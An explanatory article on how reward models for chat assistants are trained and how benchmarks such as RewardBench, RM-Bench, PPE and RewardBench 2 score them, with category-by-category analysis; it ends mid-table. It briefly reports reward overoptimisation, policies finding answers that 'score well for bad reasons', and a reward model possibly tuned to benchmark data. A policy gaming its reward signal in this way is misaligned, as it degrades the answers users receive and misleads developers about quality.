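# Interpreting Reward-Model Benchmark Scores When Chat and Factual-Accuracy Categories Diverge

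## What a reward model is and what its benchmark score records

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which should be higher for better answers. Companies and research groups use these numbers to choose among candidate answers and to train chat assistants after the language model's initial training on large amounts of text. A flaw in a reward model can carry over to every assistant trained with it, so researchers have built benchmarks that grade reward models by category.

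One reward model can score higher than another on factual accuracy but lower on chat. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models from one open language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, using different collections of compared answers as training data. The best model trained on the Tulu collection was stronger on factual items, where the wrong answers contain errors of fact, while the best model trained on the Skywork collection was stronger on Focus, the category nearest to open-ended chat, where the wrong answers miss what the user asked for. A developer can't choose between them from the two scores alone, because the choice also depends on the intended use and on what each percentage counts.

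### From compared answers to a number

A reward model learns from judgements about which answers are better. Most people can make such judgements even about things nobody can write a formula for, such as a good letter of condolence. A labeller reads a prompt with two or more answers and ranks them, and each pair in the ranking becomes a training example containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gives between six and 36 pairs per ranking. The judgements are noisy, since the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A language model can also stand in for the labeller, at lower cost.

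Some labellers rate, on a scale, how much better the chosen answer is. Developers usually discard these ratings and keep only the order, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Some information about margins is therefore lost before the reward model is trained. Meta's Llama 2 team did use the size of the preference in training, but the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing gains.

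To build the reward model itself, developers take a language model and replace the last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number. Training then needs a rule that connects these numbers to the labellers' choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. Write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a labeller picks answer A over answer B is

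P(A over B) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)]

Dividing top and bottom by exp r(x, A) gives a simpler form:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)])) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and turns a difference of zero into one half. Training adjusts the model so that the choices labellers made become as probable as possible. For each pair it lowers the loss

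loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a reward of 3 and answer B a reward of 1. The difference is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the formula predicts that labellers will pick A 88% of the time, or at odds of about 7.4 to 1. If the labeller picked A, the loss is 0.13 and training changes the rewards little. If the labeller picked B, the loss is 2.13 and the gradient on each reward is about seven times as large.

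If the rewards had been 103 and 101, every figure in this example would be the same, because the formula uses only the difference between them. The level of the rewards is therefore arbitrary. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Under the standard training objective described below, the two functions also lead to the same best policy, where the policy is the language model that developers train or steer with the rewards. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their rewards so that answers written by labellers averaged zero.

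The difference between two rewards is meaningful when both answers respond to the same prompt. Under the formula, it equals the logarithm of the odds that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. A reward of 4 for an answer about cricket and 2 for an answer about triangles therefore does not show that the cricket answer is better. Raw rewards from two reward models are not comparable either, because their ranges may be entirely different. Malik and colleagues converted rewards to ranks within each prompt before comparing them across models.

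The Bradley-Terry model also puts everything a labeller cares about on one scale. If a labeller picks a warm, well-organised answer that gets a date wrong, the loss treats that choice like any other, and the reward model learns whatever features of such answers predict being picked. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) notes that single-number models often struggle with preferences that mix correctness, readability and length, and describes a variant that outputs a separate number for each. Most reward models still return a single number, which is used to score both chat and factual items.

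### What developers do with the number

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. The policy produces N answers to a prompt, such as 16, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy's weights, but developers can also train the policy on the selected answers.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable, over thousands of rounds or more. The algorithm that made the method known is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each step small. Left alone, this process tends to find answers that score well for bad reasons, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The quantity to maximise is

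average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. For a single answer, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for that answer and the starting model's. Malik and colleagues set β at 0.05 in their PPO runs. At that setting, an answer that has become ten times as probable as at the start loses 0.05 × 2.3, or about 0.12 points of reward.

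The usual argument for the penalty is that a reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it was trained on. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety in what the policy writes. The evidence for the penalty is less clear. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured true quality with a second, "gold" reward model. In their setup, the penalty raised the score from the reward model used in training at a given distance from the starting policy, but did not measurably raise the gold score.

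Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective by another road. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalised objective has a known solution. The best policy gives each answer the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log(policy's probability / starting model's probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

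Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the last term, because the formula depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. The loss can then train the policy directly on a fixed set of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. A reward model can still help create the pairs beforehand. It scores several answers from the policy, and a high-scoring one becomes the chosen answer and a low-scoring one the rejected answer.

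Instead of using a reward model, developers can prompt an ordinary language model to act as a judge, giving it instructions, the question and the answers, and asking for a verdict or a grade. Lambert writes that such judges tend to score lower than reward models on reward-model benchmarks. The gap has at least narrowed, since judges took second and third place in Malik and colleagues' ranking, behind an ordinary reward model. However, judges' grades are coarse. On a scale from 1 to 10, judges often gave several of the four answers to a prompt the same grade, so Malik and colleagues had to award fractions of a point for ties.

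For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result, and training can then use that check instead of a reward model. In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) describe this approach alongside preference-based training and note that it works only where a verifiable answer exists. It does not cover advice, explanation or most free prose about matters of fact.

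### How a benchmark turns rewards into a percentage

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that the real test of a reward model is the quality of the language model trained with it. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the whole procedure from comparisons to trained policy.) Running that test for every candidate is far too expensive, so benchmarks use a quicker one. Each item has a prompt, an answer labeled in advance as chosen, and at least one labeled as rejected. The reward model scores each answer separately.

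On items with one rejected answer, the model earns a point when the chosen answer gets the higher reward. The share of points over all items is the pairwise accuracy:

pairwise accuracy = (number of items with r(x, chosen) > r(x, rejected)) / (number of items)

A model that assigns rewards at random scores 50% on items that pair one chosen answer with one rejected answer. Other items compare the chosen answer with three rejected ones, and the model earns a point only if it gives the chosen answer the highest reward. The share of points earned is the best-of-four accuracy. Random rewards yield 25% on this measure because the chosen answer is equally likely to take any of the four ranks. A model that ranks the chosen answer second orders two of the three pairs correctly but earns no point, so 70% best-of-four accuracy is not equivalent to 70% accuracy on pairs.

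Four benchmarks supply most of the evidence in what follows:

- **RewardBench** (March 2024), by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, was the first benchmark for reward models and uses pairs on chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.
- **RM-Bench** (October 2024), by Liu and colleagues, pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones and varies the length and formatting of both.
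- **Preference Proxy Evaluations**, or PPE (October 2024), by Frick and colleagues, combines 16,038 votes by users of the website Chatbot Arena with sets of 32 answers per prompt that a program has marked right or wrong.
- **RewardBench 2** (June 2025), by Malik and colleagues, covers factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus and ties, and scores all but the last by best-of-four accuracy.

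Before RewardBench, developers mostly tested a reward model on comparisons held back from its training data. Lambert and colleagues estimated that accuracy on such tests could reach only 60 to 70%, because the labellers disagreed with each other. They built items with a checkable reason for each label, such as a bug in the code or an incorrect fact. They also evaluated policies trained with DPO, using the probability ratio in the DPO formula as the reward.

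### What the percentage leaves out

Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards within each prompt. Changing the rewards without changing that order leaves the score the same, even if the change would greatly affect training.

A benchmark score usually doesn't record how far apart a reward model scored the right and wrong answers. Liu and colleagues give the example of a reward model scoring two short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which refers to quantum superposition, received 4.48. The other, which is wrong because it replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", received 4.47. A benchmark gives the model a full point for this, just as it would for a gap of five. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.01 corresponds to only a 50.25% probability that the correct answer is preferred. The size of errors is also lost, so two reward models can both score 80%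 even if one makes its mistakes by tiny margins and the other gives bad answers large rewards. The Ties category of RewardBench 2 partly accounts for margins. Its questions have several right answers ("Name a color of the rainbow"), and part of the score depends on whether the gap in reward between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

How much the size of the gap between two scores matters depends on how the reward model is used. Best-of-N selection keeps the top answer whether it leads by 0.01 or by 5, and DPO can train on a pair of high-scoring and low-scoring answers whatever the gap between them. In reinforcement learning the size of the gap matters, because training uses the scores themselves.

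For the same reason, the spread of rewards over the answers the policy actually writes matters. For example, a prompt might have four possible answers, and the policy might almost always write one of the middle two, each about half the time. Two invented reward models might score the four answers as follows.

| Answer, from best to worst | Share of the policy's answers | Reward model A | Reward model B |
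|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | about half | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 3 | about half | −0.01 | −0.90 |
| 4 | almost none | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Models A and B both rank the answers perfectly, and both use the full range from −1 to 1. But on the policy's own answers, the variance of the rewards is about 0.0001 for model A and about 0.81 for model B, so model A gives the policy almost no signal about which of its two usual answers to favour. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proved that such low variance slows reinforcement learning no matter how accurate the reward model is. It also showed that the same reward model can give widely spread rewards to one policy's answers and nearly equal rewards to another's. A benchmark with a fixed set of answers, such as RewardBench 2, whose answers came mostly from 20 language models, gives a reward model the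 same accuracy score whichever policy a developer plans to train.

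## What the chat categories test

In autumn 2024, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was among the highest-ranked reward models on RewardBench. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, list its score on the benchmark's Chat category as 95.8%. On PPE's set of human votes, Frick and colleagues measured 56.6% for the same model, not far above chance. Both count as tests of chat, but they differ in what is wrong with the rejected answer and in who decided that it was worse. The same goes for the other chat tests described here. (RM-Bench has a chat category too, but its rejected answers contain factual errors, so it belongs with the factuality tests.)

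### Strong models against weak ones

Lambert and colleagues built the 358 pairs of RewardBench Chat from two existing tests of chat assistants, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. In the 290 AlpacaEval pairs, the chosen answer comes from a strong model and the rejected one from a weaker model. A hundred of these pairs compare GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B, a far smaller model. The other 68 pairs come from MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers from 1 to 10. In these, the chosen answer scored 9 or 10 and the rejected one 5 or less. The team then checked the pairs by hand.

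Two answers this far apart can differ in accuracy, completeness, grammar and layout, and a reward model earns the point whichever difference it responds to. Lambert and colleagues tried to remove only one cue, length. They aimed for chosen answers that were about as long as the rejected ones or shorter, and selected 95 pairs from Llama 2 Chat 70B and Guanaco 13B so that the chosen and rejected answers have the same average length. More than ten reward models still scored above 90% on those pairs. Most of their success there probably doesn't come from length, although the two answers in a given pair can still differ in length.

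The Chat category has barely separated the leading models almost from the start. Of the 20 best open models in the 2024 paper, 18 scored above 90% on it. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM reached 99.4%, which is two errors in 358 pairs. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, first in the overall ranking, made eleven errors on Chat but beat FsfairX by almost 12 points on Chat Hard, 76.8% to 65.1%. A difference of two or three points on Chat between leading models therefore carries almost no information. A low score is more informative because most models do so well.

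### Good answers to the wrong request

Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored only 57.3% on Chat but 70.2% on Chat Hard, where it beat all but one of the 20 best open models. Chat Hard must therefore differ from Chat in more than how close its pairs are. Only 37 of the 456 pairs in Chat Hard fit the description by Wang and colleagues, who describe Chat as telling bad answers from good ones and Chat Hard as telling good answers from great ones. Those 37 pairs come from MT-Bench and match answers graded 7 or 8 against answers graded 5 or 6.

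The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, a dataset that *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) introduced for testing language models as judges. The 100 pairs in its Natural set come from existing collections of human preferences and were filtered and edited until one answer in each pair was objectively better. In the 319 pairs of its Adversarial set, the rejected answer departs from the instruction but often looks good on the surface. Chat Hard as a whole therefore mostly tests whether a reward model can detect when a polished answer doesn't do what the user asked.

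The subsets differ enough that one model can do very well on some and worse than chance on others:

| Subset | Pairs | Rejected answer | Source of the label | Starling-RM-34B | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench Hard | 37 | has a slightly lower grade | GPT-4 | 91.9% | 67.6% |
| LLMBar Natural | 100 | is worse in an ordinary way | people | 91.0% | 71.0% |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | responds to a similar prompt | people | 31.3% | 83.6% |
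| LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | responds to a similar prompt that GPT-4 wrote | GPT-4 | 39.1% | 62.0% |
| LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | is an unhelpful answer that GPT-4 wrote | GPT-4 | 76.6% | 46.8% |
| LLMBar Manual | 46 | is a trap that the creators made by hand | people | 47.8% | 71.7% |
| All of Chat Hard | 456 | | | 57.2% | 70.2% |

Starling-RM-34B got 34 of the 37 MT-Bench pairs right but only 42 of the 134 Neighbor pairs, where random rewards would get about 67. On the Neighbor pairs, it usually gave the off-target answer the higher reward. The most likely explanation is that this model rewards good writing and gives little weight to the exact request. Its overall score of 57.2% resembles that of a model that is mostly guessing, but it scored near chance on hardly any of the subsets.

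The reversal between Qwen1.5-14B-Chat's Chat and Chat Hard scores depends heavily on how the reward is calculated, so it may be weak evidence of what the model learned from its preference data. The model was trained with DPO, so its rewards are ratios of its own probabilities to those of its starting model, which Qwen's developers did not document. When Lambert and colleagues dropped the starting model and used only Qwen's own probabilities as rewards, the Chat score rose by about 31 points and the Chat Hard score fell by about 29.

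The labels are also disputed. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 decided which answer was better in three of the subsets, or 176 of the 456 pairs. Their own best reward model scored 85.7% on Chat Hard and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 91.4%, a lead of 26 pairs for Skywork. Of those 26, 23 come from the pairs that GPT-4 labelled and only three from the 280 that people labelled. Skywork's training data included comparisons that GPT-4 had judged, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had become better at predicting GPT-4's judgements in particular. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, repeats the criticism and adds that features of GPT-4's style could reveal the preferred answer.

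The team was explaining why its own model had lost, and a comparison of two models is weak evidence. Starling-RM-34B fits the explanation badly too. Zhilin Wang's review mentions that its training data also had GPT-4 labels, but it scored only 39.1% on GPTInst. Training on GPT-4's judgements is therefore not enough for a high score. It could still determine which of two top models scores higher, and by late 2024 that was the comparison developers cared about.

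### Relevance in RewardBench 2's Focus category

For the Focus category of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues applied LLMBar's method to new requests that people had typed to chat assistants in ordinary use. A language model rewrites each request slightly, and answers to the rewritten versions become the rejected answers. For example, one user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The chosen answer gives arguments on each side. One rejected answer covers the effect of the bombings on international relations, another their long-term environmental impact, and the third how American public opinion shifted. Focus has 495 items, the most of the benchmark's six categories.

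Focus is the closest thing to a chat category in RewardBench 2, but it hardly measures style. Eight language models supplied the answers, and nothing in the method makes the chosen answer warmer, clearer or better laid out than the rejected ones. A reward model that scored answers only on the quality of their prose should get about 25%, unless the rewriting leaves some trace in the answers. A model can still lose points because of style when an off-topic answer happens to be the most polished of the four. A high score therefore means that an answer's relevance to the request affects its reward enough to outweigh such differences in polish.

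Malik and colleagues checked by hand that the method works but did not check every item, and Zhilin Wang objects in a review that the labels rest on language models alone. A label could be wrong if a rewritten request stays so close to the original that its answer would satisfy the first user too. Such errors appear to be rare, because Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the paper, scored 98.4%, or about eight errors in 495 items. Few labels can be wrong unless the reward model's errors match those in the labels.

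Scores this high also leave little room for improvement on Focus, as happened with RewardBench Chat. Of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, 17 scored above 90%. General ability doesn't guarantee a high Focus score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they prompted to act as a judge, had the highest mathematics score on the list, 89.8%, and the lowest Focus score, 80.5%.

### Votes without an answer key

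The worse answers in PPE's human preference set are model responses that lost a vote on Chatbot Arena, not answers designed to be worse. A visitor to the site types any request, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 of these comparisons among 20 popular, high-performing models, with each model appearing about equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, which left 16,038 comparisons. The votes came from 6,120 people, and the requests span more than 121 languages, with just over half in English. The accuracy score excludes ties.

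The vote is the only label. Frick and colleagues deliberately did not have experts or language models check it, to avoid adding the checkers' biases. About 2,600 of the requests are mathematical. If a voter chose a wrong solution, a reward model that favours the correct one is marked wrong. The set therefore directly measures agreement with Chatbot Arena's visitors, whatever their reasons for voting as they did.

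Both answers usually come from capable assistants, and voters often disagree with one another, so scores are low and close together. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, reached 66.6%. Frick and colleagues also tested a baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, that simply favours longer answers. It scored 59.8%, above five of the trained reward models. On contests that the shorter answer won, the baseline scored only 6.1% and Starling-RM-34B fell from 62.9% overall to 39.2%, while Athene-RM-70B still scored 55.8%. Two models with similar totals on this set may therefore differ in how much of their score comes from rewarding length.

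Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy, 56.6%, which was below the length baseline. Frick and colleagues also used each reward model to rank the 20 assistants and compared the result with the ranking by votes. Skywork's rank correlation was 0.95, the highest of any reward model tested, while the length baseline's was 0.34. Skywork therefore predicted which assistants visitors liked overall very well, even though it was poor at predicting which of two answers a given visitor would pick. Low accuracy on this set is weak evidence that a reward model fails to capture what people value in general.

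The votes and the tests that have an answer key agree on which reward models are badly broken, but much less on how to rank the rest. Across 17 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between the overall RewardBench 2 score and accuracy on PPE's votes. Three of the 17 were controls that the team had deliberately made bad by training them on reversed preferences. Two scored far below all the others on both measures, while the third scored only 41.4% on RewardBench 2 but an ordinary 62.2% on the votes. Without the three controls, the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.46.

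### Style with the content held fixed

In all of these tests, the answers differ in more than style. Zhou and Li (2026) tried to isolate style in *RMGAP*. They started from 1,097 chat, writing, reasoning and safety requests. For each request, language models wrote four answers that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each of these dimensions has five levels, and the style profiles of any two answers had to differ by at least eight levels in total across the dimensions. A language model then read all four answers and wrote a new request for each one, meant to suit only that answer.

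One set of answers defines armed robbery. A terse, highly formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one goes with a request for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community safety workshop. Zhou and Li verified that the answers for mathematics and code were correct. In the other domains, they used language models to check that the answers were consistent in meaning and had people inspect 20% of the items, so it is less certain there that only style varies.

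Each answer is the chosen one for its own request and a rejected one for the other three. A reward model that always ranked the four answers in the same order, for example by favoring long and formal ones, would rank the chosen answer first for exactly one request in four and above the rejected answer in exactly half of the pairs. To beat chance, a reward model has to change its ranking when the request changes.

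Current models do this only moderately well. The highest best-of-four accuracy among 24 model configurations was 49.3%, and the highest pairwise accuracy was 70.0%. The contrast with Focus is striking because both tests set one chosen answer against three rejected ones:

| Reward model | Focus | RMGAP, chat domain |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% | 51.2% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 49.1% |
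| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 96.4% | 56.1% |

These models almost always recognise an answer to the wrong question, but about half the time they miss the style that a request calls for. Small changes in wording also affect their rankings. When Zhou and Li wrote each request in three ways, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked the four answers in the same order for all three versions in only 58% of cases.

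Some of the gap between the scores and 100% may come from the labels. Language models wrote both the answers and the tailored requests, and a real reader might be content with two of the four answers when only one is labeled correct. RMGAP also covers only styles that a request states or strongly implies, whereas most votes on Chatbot Arena concern which style people like when they haven't asked for one.

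### What a high score supports

| Test | Part played by factual accuracy | What a high score lets a reader say about the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench Chat | Mixed with every other difference between a strong and a weak answer | It tells clearly good answers from clearly bad ones, as nearly all leading models do |
| RewardBench Chat Hard | Small; most rejected answers depart from the instruction | It usually notices when a well-written answer misses the request, and it agrees with GPT-4 on the 39% of pairs that GPT-4 labelled |
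| RewardBench 2 Focus | None by design; nobody checked the facts in the chosen answers | It rewards answers to the question the user asked over answers to a similar question |
| PPE human preference | Only as much as voters noticed and cared about | It predicts the votes of Chatbot Arena's visitors, including votes for longer or mistaken answers |
| RMGAP | Held equal by verification in mathematics and code, less strictly elsewhere | It adjusts its ranking to the style that a request calls for |

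## What the factuality and correctness categories test

FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM scored almost perfectly on RewardBench Chat but only 61.3% on the chat category of RM-Bench. Chance is 50% on both. In RewardBench Chat, a stronger model usually wrote the better answer. RM-Bench pairs an accurate answer with one that contains a factual error and varies the style of both, so a reward model can't identify the better answer by how well it is written.

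A test of accuracy needs wrong answers and a way to show that they are wrong. RewardBench 2 uses language models for both in its Factuality category. In RM-Bench, a language model inserts errors and people check them. PPE compares answers with answer keys or checks them with programs.

### Errors in answers to everyday questions

The 475 items in RewardBench 2 Factuality are based on questions that people typed to chat assistants. Nine language models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered these questions. For some answers, Malik and colleagues gave the models only the question, so any errors arose naturally. For others, they also told the models to make subtle factual errors, called induced errors here.

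One user asked for the basic differences between Test cricket and one-day cricket. One of the three rejected answers includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. Another limits each innings of a Test to 90 minutes, although a Test match can last five days. The third has each team play at least four innings, although a Test has at most four in total. A reader who knows nothing about cricket might doubt the bonus because of its name, but would have no reason to doubt the 90-minute limit.

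GPT-4o labelled each answer accurate or inaccurate, and the team built each item from one answer labelled accurate and three labelled inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four. The team discarded items where Claude chose an answer labelled inaccurate, which removed about 30% of them. People checked only a sample of the remaining items.

This account comes from the paper's appendix. In the main text, Malik and colleagues write that two models independently judged the accuracy of the answers, which would be a stronger check. Picking the best of four answers doesn't confirm that the chosen answer is free of errors or that every rejected answer contains one. The weaker check is mostly enough for scoring, because a reward model gets its point by ranking the chosen answer first.

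The appendix also gives the mix as 213 natural and 269 induced items. These total 482, seven more than the category contains, and Malik and colleagues do not explain the difference. Either way, somewhat less than half of the category tests natural errors.

### What two agreeing language models can certify

Agreement between two judges is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge gives the wrong verdict on 10% of answers and their mistakes are independent. Both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so only about 1.2% of the verdicts they agree on are wrong. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every answer, and 10% of those verdicts are wrong.

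GPT-4o and Claude fall somewhere between these cases. They disagreed on about 30% of items, so they did not simply repeat each other's judgements. But both were trained on large amounts of public text, so a common misconception could lead both to the same wrong judgement. GPT-4o also wrote some of the answers, and whatever caused it to make an error could also cause it to approve the same error. The procedure Malik and colleagues describe has no step for looking up the facts. Its labels should therefore be most reliable for well-documented matters, such as the rules of cricket, and least reliable for obscure or recent ones.

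Newer models often disagree too, at least about which answer is better overall. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 each reviewed human labels from HH-RLHF, a dataset of judgements about which answers are more helpful or less harmful. Any two of the models agreed on 60 to 68% of pairs, and all three agreed on 48%. Gemini alone confirmed 191 errors, at least two models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed only 38. The models differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong. Judges probably agree more easily on factual errors than on helpfulness, but the number of errors an audit finds still depends on how many judges have to agree.

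Discarding disputed items removes some wrong labels, but it probably also makes the test easier, because competent models are most likely to disagree about the subtlest errors. For example, a reward model might get 80% of the agreed items right and 50% of the disputed ones, if those were correctly labeled. If 30% of items were disputed, its score on the full set would be 71%, but its benchmark score would be 80%. A reward model that is more accurate than both judges gains little from the extra accuracy, because it loses a point wherever it is right and both judges are wrong.

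Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the chosen answer in every item that survived the check, but it scored only 73.3% on Factuality when Malik and colleagues later tested it as a judge on the finished benchmark. The most likely reason is that it had to pick the most accurate answer in the check, but had to pick the best answer or grade answers from 1 to 10 in the test. Random variation between runs could also explain some of the difference. A low Factuality score can therefore mean that a model gives accuracy too little weight, even if it can find the errors when asked to.

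A later audit used a different method to look for wrong labels. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the choices of 114 models on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. (Land is also an author of RewardBench 2.) They modelled the probability that a model of ability θ agrees with an item's label as

P(agrees) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

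Here b is the item's difficulty and a measures how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The probability moves from c for very weak models to d for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to agree with the label, which suggests the label is wrong.

This flagged 874 of the 19,164 items they fitted, or about 5%. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Land and Bikel again used language models, though stronger ones, to decide which labels were wrong, so these rates also depend on agreement between models. The causes they found by hand included older automatic judges and errors inserted when the items were constructed.

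Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the published RewardBench 2 ranking, matched 78% of the wrong labels that the audit detected, compared with 38% for other reward models. Land and Bikel suggest that its 40 million training pairs overlap with the benchmarks' sources, or that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmarks, but they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data. The effect on its overall score is probably small. If one label in twenty were wrong, a 40-point advantage on those items would add two points.

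### Natural errors are harder to catch

Malik and colleagues also built three versions of the Factuality category, one with only natural errors, one with only induced errors, and one with both. The version with only natural errors was the hardest for reward models, though the paper gives no figure for the difference. Using natural errors alone would have left too few items, so the team kept a mixture. Whether the four answers came from one model or several made no clear difference to difficulty.

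One explanation is that a model told to make errors makes conspicuous ones, such as the bat-smacking bonus. A natural error is one a language model makes without being told to. It was probable enough under that model to be generated, so a reward model built from a similar language model may also rate it as plausible.

Label quality could also explain the lower scores on natural errors. Their labels rest only on the verdicts of GPT-4o and Claude, while labels for induced errors have extra support because the team told the model writing the answer to get something wrong. If more of the natural items are mislabeled, that alone would lower scores on them. Both effects could be present, and the ablation does not separate them.

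Making planted errors more realistic may not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) examined the errors a model made in multiplication problems. A program that planted errors reproduced nearly all of them when given 10,000 attempts at each point where the model had gone wrong, but training on planted errors still failed to teach models to correct themselves. The experiment tested models checking their own work, not reward models, but it is a reason not to assume that success on planted errors carries over to natural ones, even when the errors look alike.

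### RM-Bench's chat category

RM-Bench's chat category relies entirely on induced errors. Liu and colleagues took the prompts from AlpacaEval and removed 286 that do not concern facts about the world, leaving 519. GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers. To make the rejected answers, the team prompted a language model to insert factual errors into the chosen ones. Human annotators checked that each chosen answer was correct and each rejected answer contained an error, and the team dropped any prompt that failed either check.

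The paper's text gives 183 remaining items, but its table of statistics gives 129. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), which used the benchmark later, also lists 129, so that is probably the size of the set in use. By that count, only a quarter of the 519 prompts remained.

The rejected answer is an altered copy of the chosen one, so the two share a topic, an author (GPT-4o) and most of their content. A reward model therefore can't score well by recognising GPT-4o's writing. In the detailed versions, the rejected answers average 406 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the chosen ones 351, so preferring longer answers lowers a reward model's score even when both answers have the same format. Liu and colleagues also compare answers in different styles for each item, and the chat score averages over all of these comparisons.

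Scores are much lower than on RewardBench Chat, ranging from 55.8% to 78.6% among the 20 best reward models in the paper. Humans checked the labels, which makes them better supported than those of RewardBench 2 Factuality, but some mistakes remain. Land and Bikel show one item from this category whose chosen answer is plainly wrong. They also found cases where the chosen answer was very short and the rejected one was detailed, and the missing detail arguably mattered more than the error inserted into the rejected answer.

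In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) planted factual and safety errors at different positions in answers of different lengths, then tested whether ordinary reward models and language models prompted as judges could detect them. Accuracy depended on the error's position for both. The judges' accuracy also depended strongly on the answer's length, while the ordinary reward models handled longer answers well. RM-Bench's chat answers average a few hundred tokens at most, so its scores may not hold for reports of several pages.

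### PPE's answer keys and programs

Frick and colleagues object to planted errors because they may not resemble the errors a reward model meets in training. Their correctness set uses only errors that language models made while trying to answer correctly, and it needs no judge to label them. It draws on five existing benchmarks:

- **MMLU-Pro** has multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects.
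- **MATH** has mathematics problems with known answers.
- **GPQA** has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the sciences.
- **MBPP-Plus** has short Python programming tasks, which the benchmark checks by running tests.
- **IFEval** has requests with constraints that a program can check.

For each prompt, one of four models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-4o mini) wrote 32 answers, and the benchmark's own checker marked each one right or wrong. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right, which left 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers. To measure pairwise accuracy, they drew five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer from the same model.

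This selection removes any prompt for which a model repeats the same false claim in all 32 answers. PPE thus tests whether a reward model can pick out the correct answers when a policy is only sometimes right, which is what best-of-N selection requires. But it hardly tests whether the reward model can recognize errors that a policy makes every time.

Selected scores, as shares of pairs ranked correctly, are as follows. Chance is 0.50.

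| Benchmark | Athene-RM-70B | Claude 3.5 (judge) | Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | InternLM2-7B-Reward | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Length baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| MATH | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
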